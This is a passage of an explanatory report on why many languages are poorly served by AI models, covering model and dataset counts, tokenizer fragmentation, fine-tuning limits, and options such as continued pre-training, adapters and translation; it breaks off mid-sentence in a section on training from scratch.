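The number of models for a language is only loosely related to its number of speakers. Among 1,732 languages with at least one model, Occhini and colleagues found that a language with ten times as many speakers had, on average, about twice as many models. Differences in speaker numbers accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in model numbers (R² = 0.304, with both on a logarithmic scale). Leaving out the 20 most widely spoken languages hardly changed the result.

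| Language | Speakers | Models on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | about 85 million | 10 |
| Wu Chinese | about 80 million | 10 |
| Chittagonian (Bangladesh) | about 13 million | 1 |
| Igbo (Nigeria) | about 31 million | the same number as Breton |
| Breton (France) | about 200,000 | the same number as Igbo |

The differences are striking, but Nigerian Pidgin and Wu are only borderline statistical outliers, because languages vary so widely around the average trend that dozens would fall as far below it by ordinary variation. The speaker figures also include second-language speakers. Many speakers of Nigerian Pidgin can write to a model in English, and most literate speakers of Wu can write to one in Mandarin. This doesn't help people who speak only Pidgin, but not all 85 million people are left without a model they can use.

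Languages with unusually many models for their size are mostly European. They include Finnish and several Saami languages, whose many models Occhini and colleagues attribute to the European Union's support for minority languages. They also include Latin, Ancient Greek and Old English, which have no native speakers but plenty of text free of copyright. Enthusiasm also matters, as when Microsoft added Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, to its translation service in 2013. Somali, Cantonese and Igbo had no machine translation at the time, according to Occhini and colleagues.

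Rich countries do not necessarily have models for a larger share of their languages. At least one model exists for 14.7 per cent of Nigeria's languages, 14 per cent of those in the United States and 6.8 per cent of Australia's. Many of the American and Australian languages are Indigenous ones with very few speakers, so these figures reflect the poor coverage of minority languages more than national wealth.

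In one of Occhini and colleagues' analyses, the strongest predictor of how many models a language has was whether it had a Bible translation. Missionaries have translated the Bible into languages with little other published writing, and researchers use these translations because each verse matches a verse in English. Wang and colleagues estimate that Bible translations cover 23 per cent of the world's languages, compared with 4 per cent for Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The number of speakers and the amount of translated text and recorded speech also helped predict the number of models.

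Some languages have material that developers have not yet used. Occhini and colleagues built an index, EQUATE, that combines data, internet access and social conditions to estimate where developers could most easily build language technology. It identifies 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that have fewer than three models but look ready for more. The index's weights come from expert surveys, and Occhini and colleagues stress that a high score does not show that speakers want the technology.

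### What a count of models leaves out

A model's page on Hugging Face shows that somebody made an effort, but the model may work badly or not at all. Occhini and colleagues acknowledge this and checked their results against benchmarks mentioned in research papers, which were just as concentrated. Below rank 196, a language was more likely than not to have no benchmark.

The English total is inflated for a different reason. Hugging Face gives a separate page to every fine-tuned or compressed version of a model, and many of these are near-duplicates. Jernite and Luccioni counted nearly 1,000 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B alone. The 50,000 models that English gained in a year are therefore mostly not new pre-trained models, and Occhini and colleagues agree that another English model adds little. For a clinic, one good Igbo model would be more useful than thousands of variations on the same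 English one. The totals do show that people build on existing models overwhelmingly in English.

The count also combines text and speech models. Occhini and colleagues included speech models so as not to leave out languages that people rarely write. The choice is reasonable, but it means that a language with ten models may have none that accept text as input.

Labels can also make a language seem worse served than it is. Malay, as broadly defined in Massoud and Ahmadi's index, has about 250 million speakers but scores only 24 out of 100, because developers label most of the relevant text and models as Indonesian, which ranks 11th in the world. Occhini and colleagues place Congo Swahili among the languages at the bottom, yet its speakers may get some use from the many models labelled simply "Swahili".

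### Which languages have datasets?

Adding a language to a model requires text in that language, and English dominates the available text too. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) examines about 554,000 datasets that were on Hugging Face on 1 December 2025. It compares each language's share of the data, measured by file size, with its share of Common Crawl pages and of the world's speakers.

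| Language | Share of speakers | Share of web pages | Share of dataset volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 42.1% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 14.3% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Spanish | 6.8% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Arabic | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| French | 3.8% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| Russian | 3.1% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| German | 1.6% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Japanese | 1.5% | 5.6% | 3.1% |

Multilingual datasets that include English make up another 29.8 per cent, so the totals for the other languages are higher than the table shows. Even so, Spanish has a far smaller share of the datasets than of the web. There is much Spanish text that nobody has yet packaged for training, at least on this site.

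The datasets carry labels for 7,934 languages, more than most estimates of the number of living languages. Only 306 of these have a dataset of their own, and the other 96 per cent appear only in multilingual datasets, usually in just a few. These figures are rough because uploaders choose the labels and only about a tenth of datasets have a language label. English may well be under-counted, since people who upload English text often don't think to label it.

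Demand has begun to shift slightly away from English-only datasets. They account for 79.4 per cent of all downloads since the site opened, but 67.6 per cent of those in November 2025. Most of the difference went to multilingual datasets that include English, whose share rose from 11.8 to 20.1 per cent.

Languages with text collections tend to have models too. In Massoud and Ahmadi's index, the correlation between the two is 0.91, partly because developers train their models on the same few web collections. Many languages' scores also depend on a few releases. A language with only grammars and dictionaries scores at most about 17 out of 100, so a score of 20 requires some digital resources. When Massoud and Ahmadi removed FineWeb2, mmBERT or Apertus from their calculations, one at a time, between 435 and 771 languages dropped below 20.

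## What goes wrong when a model is fine-tuned on a language it has not learned?

Suppose the clinic team downloads a model trained on hardly any text in the team's language and fine-tunes it on 5,000 labelled messages. The tokenizer will split the words into fragments that the model has learned little about, and 5,000 labels are far too few to teach it what those fragments mean. The training will still run without an error, and the finished tool will still put every message into a category.

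### Words in fragments

Most current tokenizers can split a word into bytes, the units in which computers store text, if the word was rare in the text used to build the tokenizer. The Gujarati word for "language", ભાષા, has four characters and takes up 12 bytes, so in the worst case it becomes 12 tokens. The English word is usually a single token. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) gives the example of an Arabic word meaning "and they will recognize it". GPT-2's tokenizer, which was built from English text, cuts it into eleven pieces, mostly single letters. Llama 3.1's tokenizer keeps larger pieces that have their own meaning.

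Some tokenizers instead replace any character they lack with a symbol for "unknown". In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) found that the tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model for Portuguese, did this to as much as half the text in non-Latin scripts. Two different messages can then become the same sequence of symbols, and fine-tuning cannot teach the model to tell them apart.

Unknown symbols also make token counts misleadingly low. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that the tokenizer of Google's T5 needs only a fifth as many tokens for Chinese as for English. Google trained T5 on English, German, French and Romanian, so unknown symbols are a likelier explanation than the paper's presumption that the vocabulary includes many Chinese characters.

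### One sentence in two languages

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives token counts for a short greeting in 20 languages. The English version starts "Hello, my name is GPT-4o. I'm a new type of language model" and has 17 words. The Gujarati version has 16. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. The last column of the table shows how much English text would have the same content as a 128,000-token window full of Gujarati.

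| Tokenizer | English tokens | Gujarati tokens | Gujarati tokens per word | Window's content, in English tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's previous one | 27 | 145 | 9.1 | 24,000 |
| GPT-4o's | 24 | 33 | 2.1 | 93,000 |

With the newer tokenizer, the Gujarati greeting needs 38 per cent more tokens than the English one, so it costs 38 per cent more at the same price per token. Most of the computing increases by the same proportion. With the older tokenizer, the Gujarati greeting needed more than five times as many tokens as the English one. The newer tokenizer is still in use, and *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) lists it for OpenAI's GPT-5 family and its open-weight gpt-oss models.

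OpenAI picked this greeting to advertise an improvement, and other tokenizers do much worse on Gujarati. In *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), Qwen3's tokenizer needed 6.8 times as many tokens for Gujarati as for English, 9.0 times as many for Burmese and 9.8 times as many for Odia, another Indian language. For Khmer, Serval found a ratio of 2.4 with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer and 14.3 with Mistral's. A team choosing between released models should therefore first compare how many tokens each one needs for the team's language.

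OpenAI's newer tokenizer also splits some languages into far more tokens than English. When Câmara ran 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through it, the Amharic version took 6.8 times as many tokens as the English. At that ratio, a 128,000-token window filled with Amharic would hold about as much text as 19,000 tokens of English. Languages written in Latin script can have high counts too. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with tone marks, needed 2.37 times as many tokens as English, more than Bengali at 1.56.

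Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, found that all 20 African languages measured had higher fertility (more tokens per word) than English with every tokenizer tested. Gemma 4's tokenizer did best, averaging 2.38 times the English figure. These ratios overstate how many extra tokens a text needs in languages that use fewer words to express the same thing. For example, the Telugu version of OpenAI's greeting has 2.3 times as many tokens per word as the English, but only 1.9 times as many tokens in total, because it has fewer words (14).

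### Fragments the model knows little about

A model first turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Training adjusts a token's vector mainly when that token appears in the text. After pre-training, the vector for a common English word reflects millions of sentences, while the vector for a rare Gujarati fragment may have hardly changed from its random starting values.

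Single bytes, by contrast, appear constantly, but each is part of many characters in many scripts, so its vector carries little information about any one of them. The model's later layers have to identify which bytes form a letter, which letters form a word and what the word means. They can only learn this from a lot of text in the language.

Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, checked how well the vocabulary of Google's multilingual BERT fitted some of its smaller languages. About 29,300 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary, appeared in the Yoruba Wikipedia. But that Wikipedia had only about 0.9 million words, or roughly 31 for each of those tokens. Since a few tokens account for most of any text, many of the others would have appeared only a handful of times.

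Fine-tuning adds little to this. At 30 tokens each, the clinic's 5,000 messages come to 150,000 tokens. The Tagalog Wikipedia text that Cruz and Cheng used for pre-training was 260 times as long. Fine-tuning a model to sort messages also gives it only one label to predict per message, whereas pre-training gives it many tokens to predict in every passage. With 58 categories, as in Kenya, each label carries at most log₂ 58 ≈ 5.9 bits of information. All 5,000 labels carry less than 4 kilobytes, about the size of a 600-word text file.

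This may still be enough for a model to learn that a certain string of fragments usually means bleeding, but not to learn how the language expresses negation or to write a reply in it. Sorting by topic often requires only spotting a few words, which is why older word-counting methods did so well on the Rwandan messages. Fine-tuning is also a poor way to add facts. Câmara cites a 2024 experiment in which models learned new facts slowly during fine-tuning and made more false statements as they learned them.

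### Does fragmentation lower accuracy?

In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on AfriMMLU, a set of 9,000 multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. On average, the models scored 30 percentage points lower in these languages than in English. The researchers could measure fertility, the average number of tokens per word, for ten of the models. They fitted a straight line for each of these models in each of five subjects to see whether accuracy fell as fertility rose.

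All 50 lines sloped downwards. Of these slopes, 24 were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after a correction for multiple tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 points. The link was weakest for questions about global facts, where no slope remained significant after the correction.

The fifty-out-of-fifty result is weaker evidence than it seems, because every comparison uses the same few languages and the same questions. A bigger problem is that a language with little text online tends to get both a poor tokenizer and a poorly trained model, and either could lower its scores. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge this and call their result a correlation. The two models that reasoned step by step before answering had the smallest gaps, 15 points for OpenAI's o1 and 23 for DeepSeek R1, so high fertility does not set a fixed limit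 on accuracy.

### Does doubling the tokens quadruple the cost?

Lundin and colleagues also write that training costs four times as much for a language that needs twice as many tokens. They estimate that a training run like that of Llama 3.1 405B would cost $420 million instead of $105 million. They reason that an operation called attention compares each token with the others in the sequence, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence's length.

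But attention is only part of the work. A fuller version of the earlier cost formula is

C ≈ D(6N + 12hws)

where D is again the number of training tokens and N the number of parameters, *h* is the number of layers, *w* the length of each vector and *s* the number of tokens in a sequence. The second term is the cost of attention. Developers usually cut training text into sequences of a fixed length. Twice as many tokens then make twice as many sequences of the same length, and the cost doubles.

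Developers could also double *s*, so that each sequence holds as much content as before. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and sequences of 8,192 tokens, attention accounts for about 21 per cent of the computation, and doubling both D and *s* multiplies the total by 2.4. With sequences of about 30,000 tokens, attention would account for half the computation and the total would triple. It would quadruple only if attention accounted for nearly all the computation.

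With twice as many tokens, the clinic team's fine-tuning job would take about 40 minutes and cost about two dollars, instead of 20 minutes and one dollar. The extra tokens matter more once the tool is running, because the team pays for them with every message.

### When multilingual BERT did worse than no pre-trained model

A model can be trained on too little text even in a language it officially supports. Wu and Dredze fine-tuned multilingual BERT to find the names of people, places and organisations in 99 of its 104 languages, and compared the results with published scores for an older method that used no pre-trained language model. They grouped the languages by the size of their Wikipedia, and the table shows average F1 scores, out of 100, for some of these groups.

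| Size of Wikipedia | Languages | Older method | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 11 MB | 4 | 93.1 | 82.2 |
| 11 to 22 MB | 6 | 91.6 | 81.3 |
| 22 to 44 MB | 19 | 83.2 | 77.4 |
| 44 to 88 MB | 12 | 88.0 | 85.8 |
| 177 to 354 MB | 15 | 84.7 | 91.3 |

The top three rows cover the 30 per cent of languages with the least text. For Gujarati, one of these languages, multilingual BERT scored 55.4 and the older method 76.0. Wu and Dredze concluded that people working on such languages should not rely on multilingual BERT alone.

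The finding rests almost entirely on the name-finding task. Wu and Dredze also tested grammatical analysis, but Irish was the only language from the bottom 30 per cent for which they had data, and multilingual BERT did better than the older method on two of its three measures. An automatic process generated the name-finding labels from Wikipedia, and the older method's score of 99.4 for Chechen suggests that some of the tests were very easy.

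One possible explanation was that larger languages had crowded out smaller ones in multilingual BERT. To test this, Wu and Dredze trained separate models for Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yoruba. These nearly always did worse than multilingual BERT, and the main problem was a shortage of text. The best Mongolian model scored 58.9 at recognising names, against 64.7 for multilingual BERT and 76.4 for the older method.

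More training text helped. Facebook trained XLM-RoBERTa on Common Crawl instead of Wikipedia, which raised the amount of Mongolian from 6 million tokens to 248 million. Wu and Dredze noted at the time that the new model beat a Wikipedia-based one in Swahili and Urdu on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Their own result is therefore a poor guide to how today's models handle Mongolian or Gujarati, but it may still apply to languages with only a few million words online.

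### How models do in 2026

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* tests models on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "acts" and "act", where only one sentence is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The test has 121,305 pairs in 101 languages. The table shows average accuracy for the largest model tested in each of six families, before and after post-training by its developers.

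| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% |

The bottom group includes dead languages such as Gothic and Hittite, so its average does not reflect living languages alone. Scores also vary widely within the group. In eight to ten of the 101 languages, depending on the model family, even the largest base model did no better than chance. The test covers only subject-verb agreement, but a model that fails it has not learned the basics of the language.

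Post-training did the most damage in languages with little text. After post-training, Gemma 4's largest model got wrong 8 per cent of the pairs that its base model had got right in the best-resourced languages, and 25 per cent in the least-resourced. A team working on a small language may therefore do better to fine-tune the base model than the chatbot made from it, although the study did not test this directly.

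Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, gave models the same school mathematics problems in 15 languages and estimated how much model size and the language's presence on the web each contributed to the results. Doubling a model's parameters improved results about as much as having roughly 15 times as many web pages in the language, or about four doublings. (The coefficients in their main results imply a little less, about three and a half doublings.) A model with 32 billion parameters did about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion did in English.

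Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters solved 92 per cent of the problems in English but only 32 per cent in Marathi. The newer Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, reasoning step by step, solved 98 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Marathi. A larger released model can therefore make up for much of the missing text, if the team can afford to run it. But the estimate comes from languages with a real presence on the web, the smallest of them Icelandic, and may not hold for a language with almost no text online.

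Enevoldsen and colleagues also checked whether a model did worse in a language when it split that language's words into more tokens than other models did, and found no significant effect. This is evidence against the idea that fragmentation alone causes most of the gap. It is not conclusive, because languages whose grammar differs more from English also tend to have more tokens per word, and the analysis could not fully separate the two effects.

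### Languages missing from the training text

A model can be useful for a language it was not trained on if it was trained on a close relative written in the same script. "My name is" is *my naam is* in Afrikaans and *mijn naam is* in Dutch. A Dutch model probably has tokens with well-trained vectors for *naam* and *is*, and it has already learned how Dutch sentences work. Fine-tuning on Afrikaans can build on both. When Wu and Dredze trained a small model on Afrikaans and Dutch together, its score for finding Afrikaans names rose only from 90.9 to 91.9, still below multilingual BERT's 93.4.

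Some of what a model learns carries over to a language it has never seen. Wu and Dredze cite an experiment by Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama, who took a BERT model trained only on English, froze its inner layers and trained new token vectors for another language. The model then worked reasonably well in that language, which suggests that the inner layers depend less on the language than the vectors do. But training the new vectors took far more raw text than a few thousand labelled messages contain.

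A familiar script also reduces fragmentation. Tucano's tokenizer, built for Portuguese, used about 24 per cent fewer tokens for Guarani and Quechua than the best of the six general-purpose tokenizers Câmara tested. Câmara, who founded a company that develops language models, suggests that part of the difference comes from spelling conventions taken from Spanish and Portuguese. Tucano's tokenizer turned much of the text in other scripts into unknown symbols.

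Being related to a well-covered language does not always help. Among the 29 languages with the smallest Wikipedias in Wu and Dredze's study, multilingual BERT beat the older method in seven, including Luxembourgish, West Frisian and Icelandic. But it lost in Bavarian, which is about as close to German as Luxembourgish is.

The contrast is starker on the mathematics test, where the 22-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM solved 63 per cent of the problems in English and 2 per cent in Marathi. EuroLLM's developers trained it mainly for European languages but also included Hindi, which is related to Marathi and uses the same script. Some of the failures may come from the test's strict rules on how to write the answer. Nobody had fine-tuned the model on Marathi before the test, and continued pre-training on enough Marathi text might have helped it use much more of what it had learned from Hindi.

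## When is it better to adapt a released model, and when to train a new one?

A team whose language is missing from a released model, or barely present in it, can train the model further, translate text into a language the model knows, or train a new model. Which of these will work depends largely on how much text exists in the team's language. *BYOL* ("Bring Your Own Language"; Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) suggests one of these options based on how many words the language has in FineWeb2, the web collection used to train Apertus.

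| Words in FineWeb2 | Suggested route |
|---|---|
| 5 million or fewer | Translate the user's text into English, run an English model and translate the answer back |
| 5 million to 2 billion | Continued pre-training, followed by fine-tuning |
| 2 billion to 100 billion | Fine-tuning for the task |
| over 100 billion | Existing models already work well |

The boundaries are rough, and Zamir and colleagues tried their routes on only three languages. They do not recommend training from scratch for any group, and they consider it infeasible for languages in the top two rows because those languages have too little text.

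### Training a released model further

Continued pre-training needs raw text in the language. Portuguese is a useful test case because Brazilian researchers have adapted two generations of Meta's Llama this way. *PoETa v2* (Almeida, Pires and colleagues, 2025) compared the adapted models with the originals on 44 Portuguese tasks, using a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

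| Original model | Adapted model | Portuguese tokens added | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | Sabiá 7B | 10 billion | 19.9 | 32.4 | 12.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Curió 7B | 100 billion | 29.5 | 34.8 | 5.3 |

Curió gained less than half as much as Sabiá from ten times as much text. The most likely reason is that Curió started from Llama 2, which was already much better at Portuguese than Sabiá's starting model, Llama 1, and so had less to gain. After adaptation, the two models scored only 2.4 points apart.

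Neither project cost much by the standards of pre-training. *Sabiá* (2023) estimates that computing for the 7-billion-parameter model cost about $9,000, and says the team stopped after one and a half passes through its text because of the expense. At the H100 rental price of late 2026, the same training would cost about $900. *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) estimates about $7,000 for Curió and $1,400 for a variant trained on only 20 billion tokens, chosen for their educational and scientific content. According to *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), the variant did better than the full version on Portuguese tests. Careful selection can therefore matter more than quantity, at least for a language with enough text to select from.

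Curió improved by 10.9 points on tasks about Brazil but lost 2.8 on code and 2.6 on mathematics, and its score on a set of English tasks fell from 29.7 to 27.2. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting, and usually limit it by mixing some text in the original language into the new training data. Training on more Portuguese did not reliably improve knowledge of Brazilian culture either. *BRoverbs* (2025) tracked a smaller version of Curió, with 1.1 billion parameters, through its training and found mixed results on Brazilian proverbs, perhaps because the text contained few of them or because the model was too small.

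Without any adaptation to Portuguese, Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.5 on the same 44 tasks, far above both Sabiá and Curió. Meta had trained it on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2. Portuguese speakers gained more from Meta's next general release than from either adaptation. Speakers of a language with far less text cannot count on a similar gain, since even the largest models of 2026 make many basic grammatical errors in the least-resourced languages.

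Zamir and colleagues adapted Google's Gemma 3 to two such languages, Māori and Chichewa. Chichewa is widely spoken in Malawi, where English is an official language but fewer than 4 per cent of people speak it. They used a large language model to clean up and expand the available web text, added educational text machine-translated from English, and mixed in some English text to preserve the models' English ability. They continued pre-training on this mixture, then fine-tuned the models on instructions. The resulting models scored about 12 per cent better on average than strong multilingual models across 12 tests, and the 4-billion-parameter versions beat the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

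They then combined each new model with Google's own chatbot version of Gemma by simple arithmetic on the weights:

M = G + α(I − G) + β(E − G)

Here G is the original base model, I is Google's chatbot version and E is the model adapted to Chichewa or Māori. I − G is the change from Google's post-training, which taught the model skills such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests. E − G is the change from adapting the model to the new language, and α and β set how much of each change to add. The method needs no further training, but it works only because all three models started from the same weights. A team that trained its own model from scratch could not add Google's post-training to it this way.

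### Giving the model new tokens

Continued pre-training alone doesn't change the tokenizer, so a model that splits the clinic's messages into fragments will keep doing so. Before that training, the team can add tokens for its own language. Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) did this in *ALLaM* when they adapted Llama 2 to Arabic for Saudi Arabia's National Center for AI. They built a tokenizer from Arabic text and added its tokens to Llama's tokenizer, skipping any already there. The combined tokenizer needed about as few tokens per Arabic word as one built for Arabic alone.

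Each new token also needs a starting vector. Random numbers would work eventually, but Bari and colleagues found it much faster to split each new token with the old tokenizer and average the vectors of the pieces. If the old tokenizer cut a word into three pieces with vectors *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃, the word's new vector starts as (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃)/3.

The new vectors still need a lot of text to become useful, and few languages have anything like the amount Bari and colleagues used for Arabic. They used 540 billion tokens of Arabic, half of it machine-translated from English, and 660 billion tokens of English and code. They had tried six mixtures, and 45 per cent Arabic worked best.

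A team can avoid poorly chosen word pieces by starting from a model that reads single bytes. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026) fine-tuned two Google models to translate Tangkhul, a language of north-east India that was absent from their pre-training, into English. It scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. ByT5, which reads bytes, scored 40.0, while the small version of mT5, which uses word pieces, scored 12.2. ByT5 also had four times as many parameters, so reading bytes accounts for only part of the difference.

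This result is one of the clearest counterexamples to the claim that fine-tuning only helps speakers of covered languages. The paper's score of 0.03 for mT5 before fine-tuning is less informative than it looks, because Google pre-trained mT5 only to fill gaps in text. Without fine-tuning, it would fail at translating French too. Translating from Tangkhul into English is also easier than the reverse, because the model can already generate English and only has to learn to interpret Tangkhul.

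### One small adapter per language

Because LoRA and similar methods leave the main model unchanged, a developer can keep one shared model and load a different adapter for each language. At two bytes per parameter, an adapter with 40 million parameters takes up about 80 megabytes, so adapters for 100 languages would need about 8 gigabytes, compared with 1,600 gigabytes for 100 full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model. Training an adapter for one language also cannot damage the model's performance in another.

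The data an adapter needs depends on what it has to learn. *COMPASS* (Flynn, 2026) describes an earlier system, MAD-X, that stacks a language adapter and a task adapter. The clinic team could train the language adapter on raw text in its own language and the task adapter on labelled English messages, then use them together.

Flynn's own method trains a single adapter on task examples in the target language and adds examples from other languages to fill gaps. It groups texts by meaning and compares the topics in the training set with those that users ask about. If patients often write about breastfeeding but the local examples rarely mention it, the method looks for breastfeeding examples in other languages. In tests on Phi-4-Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, this consistently worked better than choosing examples from the most similar languages. But the method needs users' questions, which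 a team launching its first tool does not yet have.

In *Modular Monolingual Adaptation using Pretrained Language Models*, Kumar and Dušek (2026) propose combining a tokenizer built for the language with training only part of the model, as a compromise between a small adapter and full training.

### Making more text by machine

When a language has a translation system but little text of its own, developers can translate English text and train on the result. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, tested this by training small models from scratch on Indonesian and Tamil. Some were trained only on human-written text, some only on translations, and some on translations followed by a smaller amount of human-written text. The table shows how often the largest models, with 774 million parameters, ranked a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one. Guessing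 would score 50 per cent.

| Training text | Indonesian | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Human text only (4.3 billion tokens for Indonesian, 5 billion for Tamil) | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Translations only (2.9 billion; 4.8 billion) | 49.7% | 62.8% |
| Translations, then human text (1 billion; 2.5 billion) | 54.5% | 72.8% |

For Tamil, a model trained on translations and half as much human text matched the one trained on human text alone. The 1.9-point difference between them means little because Tamil scores varied erratically with model size. Among the models trained on human text, for example, the smallest scored 71.5 per cent and the middle one 62.8. A steadier measure, how well the models predicted human-written text, supports the same conclusion. With equal amounts of human text, models that were first trained on translations did better in both languages.

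Training on text translated from English worked surprisingly well for Tamil, given that the translation system scored only 4.6 BLEU, compared with 38.7 for Indonesian. Translations were less useful for spotting abusive messages, where models needed more text written by native speakers. Velasco and Roque also tried simplifying the English before translating it, but this made the models worse at predicting human text, probably because the translations were less varied.

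Many languages have no translation system but do have a word list, often one of the first things linguists produce when they document a language. Wang and colleagues used such lists, most with about 5,000 entries, to adapt multilingual BERT to 19 languages it had not been trained on, including Igbo, Wolof and Māori. They took English sentences and replaced each word that appeared in the list with its translation, ignoring differences in grammar and word order. The Maltese version of a sentence therefore mixed Maltese and English words, in English order.

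Even so, fine-tuning on labelled English sentences together with these altered copies raised the average score from 36.5 to 45.2 out of 100, without using any real sentences in the language. Scores rose by 15 points for labelling parts of speech, but by only 2.2 for finding names in Wikipedia text. A score of 45 is still too low for most practical uses, but the clinic team could try the method quickly. With a bilingual dictionary, they could convert labelled English messages into rough training examples within hours.

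### Translating the messages instead

The team could also translate the patients' messages into English without changing the model. This requires a good translation system but no raw text for training. In Rwanda, English models did better than multilingual ones when a professional had translated the patients' conversations. A live service would need machine translation instead.

*Translation as a Computationally Efficient Bridge* (Muizelaar, Rivetti and colleagues, 2026) compared English BERT models fine-tuned on text translated from Bulgarian, Chinese, Dutch, Italian and Russian with BERT models made for those languages. Across six tasks, translation did as well or better in 53.3 per cent of cases. It helped most often with answering questions, labelling parts of speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It often did worse at finding names and detecting hate speech, where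 exact wording matters, and it worked better for Dutch than for Chinese.

Both titles mention low-resource languages, but all five languages have plenty of text and good translation systems. The result therefore doesn't answer the clinic team's question. It suggests that an English model with translated input is a reasonable, inexpensive substitute for a model in the user's own language when translation is good, but it provides no evidence about what happens when translation is poor.

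Translation is more attractive when a large model is weak in the original language. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) gave two models claims to check, along with the correct evidence.

| Model and language | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy after translation into English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Romanian | 17.9% | 50.5% |
| Llama, Greek | 24.7% | 64.2% |
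| Qwen, Romanian | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| Qwen, Greek | 46.8% | 51.1% |

Llama was weaker than Qwen in both languages and gained far more from translation. Even then, it scored well below the 80 per cent it reached on the English originals. The researchers attribute this gap partly to meaning lost in translation.

Zamir and colleagues consider translation the only practical route for languages with 5 million words of text or fewer. They tested it on Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada. They collected matching Inuktitut and English sentences from news articles and children's books, then added more pairs by using an early version of their translator to turn untranslated Inuktitut sentences into English, a method called back-translation. Their final translator scored about 4 BLEU points higher than a commercial one. A model that answered questions through it was about 14 per cent more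 accurate than the same approach without translation.

The clinic's tool has to read messages but not reply to them, so the team only needs a translator into English, whereas a chatbot would need translation in both directions. But any translation error passes to the classifier. If the translator drops a "not" or mistranslates a slang word for bleeding, fine-tuning the English classifier cannot recover the lost meaning.

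Zamir and colleagues compare translation systems for languages without a test set by translating English sentences into the language and back, then measuring how much of the original survives. The check takes little effort and covers any topic, but a system that leaves English words untranslated would score very well, so someone who speaks the language still has to read a sample.

### How much text does a new model need?

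*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough comparison of adapting a released model with training a new one. The study covers 774 training runs, with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters, training text in more than 400 languages and tests in 48. It measures quality by loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen.

For each language tested, Longpre and colleagues trained two models of the same size on the same text, all of it in that language. One started from scratch, and the other started from a multilingual model already trained on text in 420 languages. They call the second approach fine-tuning, although it is usually called continued pre-training.

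The adapted model did better at first, but the new model overtook it as training continued. For models with 2 billion parameters, this happened after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. It was therefore better to adapt the multilingual model when training on fewer than 144 billion tokens, and to start from scratch when training on more than 283 billion. Longpre and colleagues have no explanation for why the new model pulled ahead sooner in some languages.

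Larger models cross over later. Longpre and colleagues fitted a rule for the amount of computing, C, at which a new model with N parameters overtakes an adapted one:

C ≈ k × N^1.65

The paper gives two different values for the constant k, one in the text and one in a graph caption. We can check both by calculating the number of tokens, D, which equals C/6N because C = 6ND. For 2 billion parameters, N^1.65 is about 2.22 × 10¹⁵.

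| Value of k | Computing at the crossover | Tokens at the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 1,113,708 (text) | 2.47 × 10²¹ | 206 billion |
| 10,283,128 (caption) | 2.28 × 10²² | 1.9 trillion |

Only the first value fits the measured range of 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, so the second is probably a mistake. The text also mislabels the formula for C as a formula for log(C), which would give C more than 10²⁰ digits.

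The table below shows the rule's crossovers for three model sizes, using the first value of k. The cost is based on the same speed and rent as the worked example of pre-training, and the last column is for a language with 2 billion tokens of text.

| Parameters | Tokens at the crossover | Cost of computing | Passes through 2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 31 billion | about $40 | 16 |
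| 2 billion | 206 billion | about $5,100 | 103 |
| 8 billion | 508 billion | about $50,000 | 254 |

A university could afford any of these runs, but most languages don't have enough text. Based on the measured range instead of the rule, a new 2-billion-parameter model for a language with 2 billion tokens would have to train on all of that text between 72 and 141 times to catch up with an adapted model.

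Repeated text teaches a model less each time. Longpre and colleagues account for this elsewhere in the study by converting the tokens a model reads, D, into a smaller "effective" number. If a language has U different tokens and D is larger than U, then

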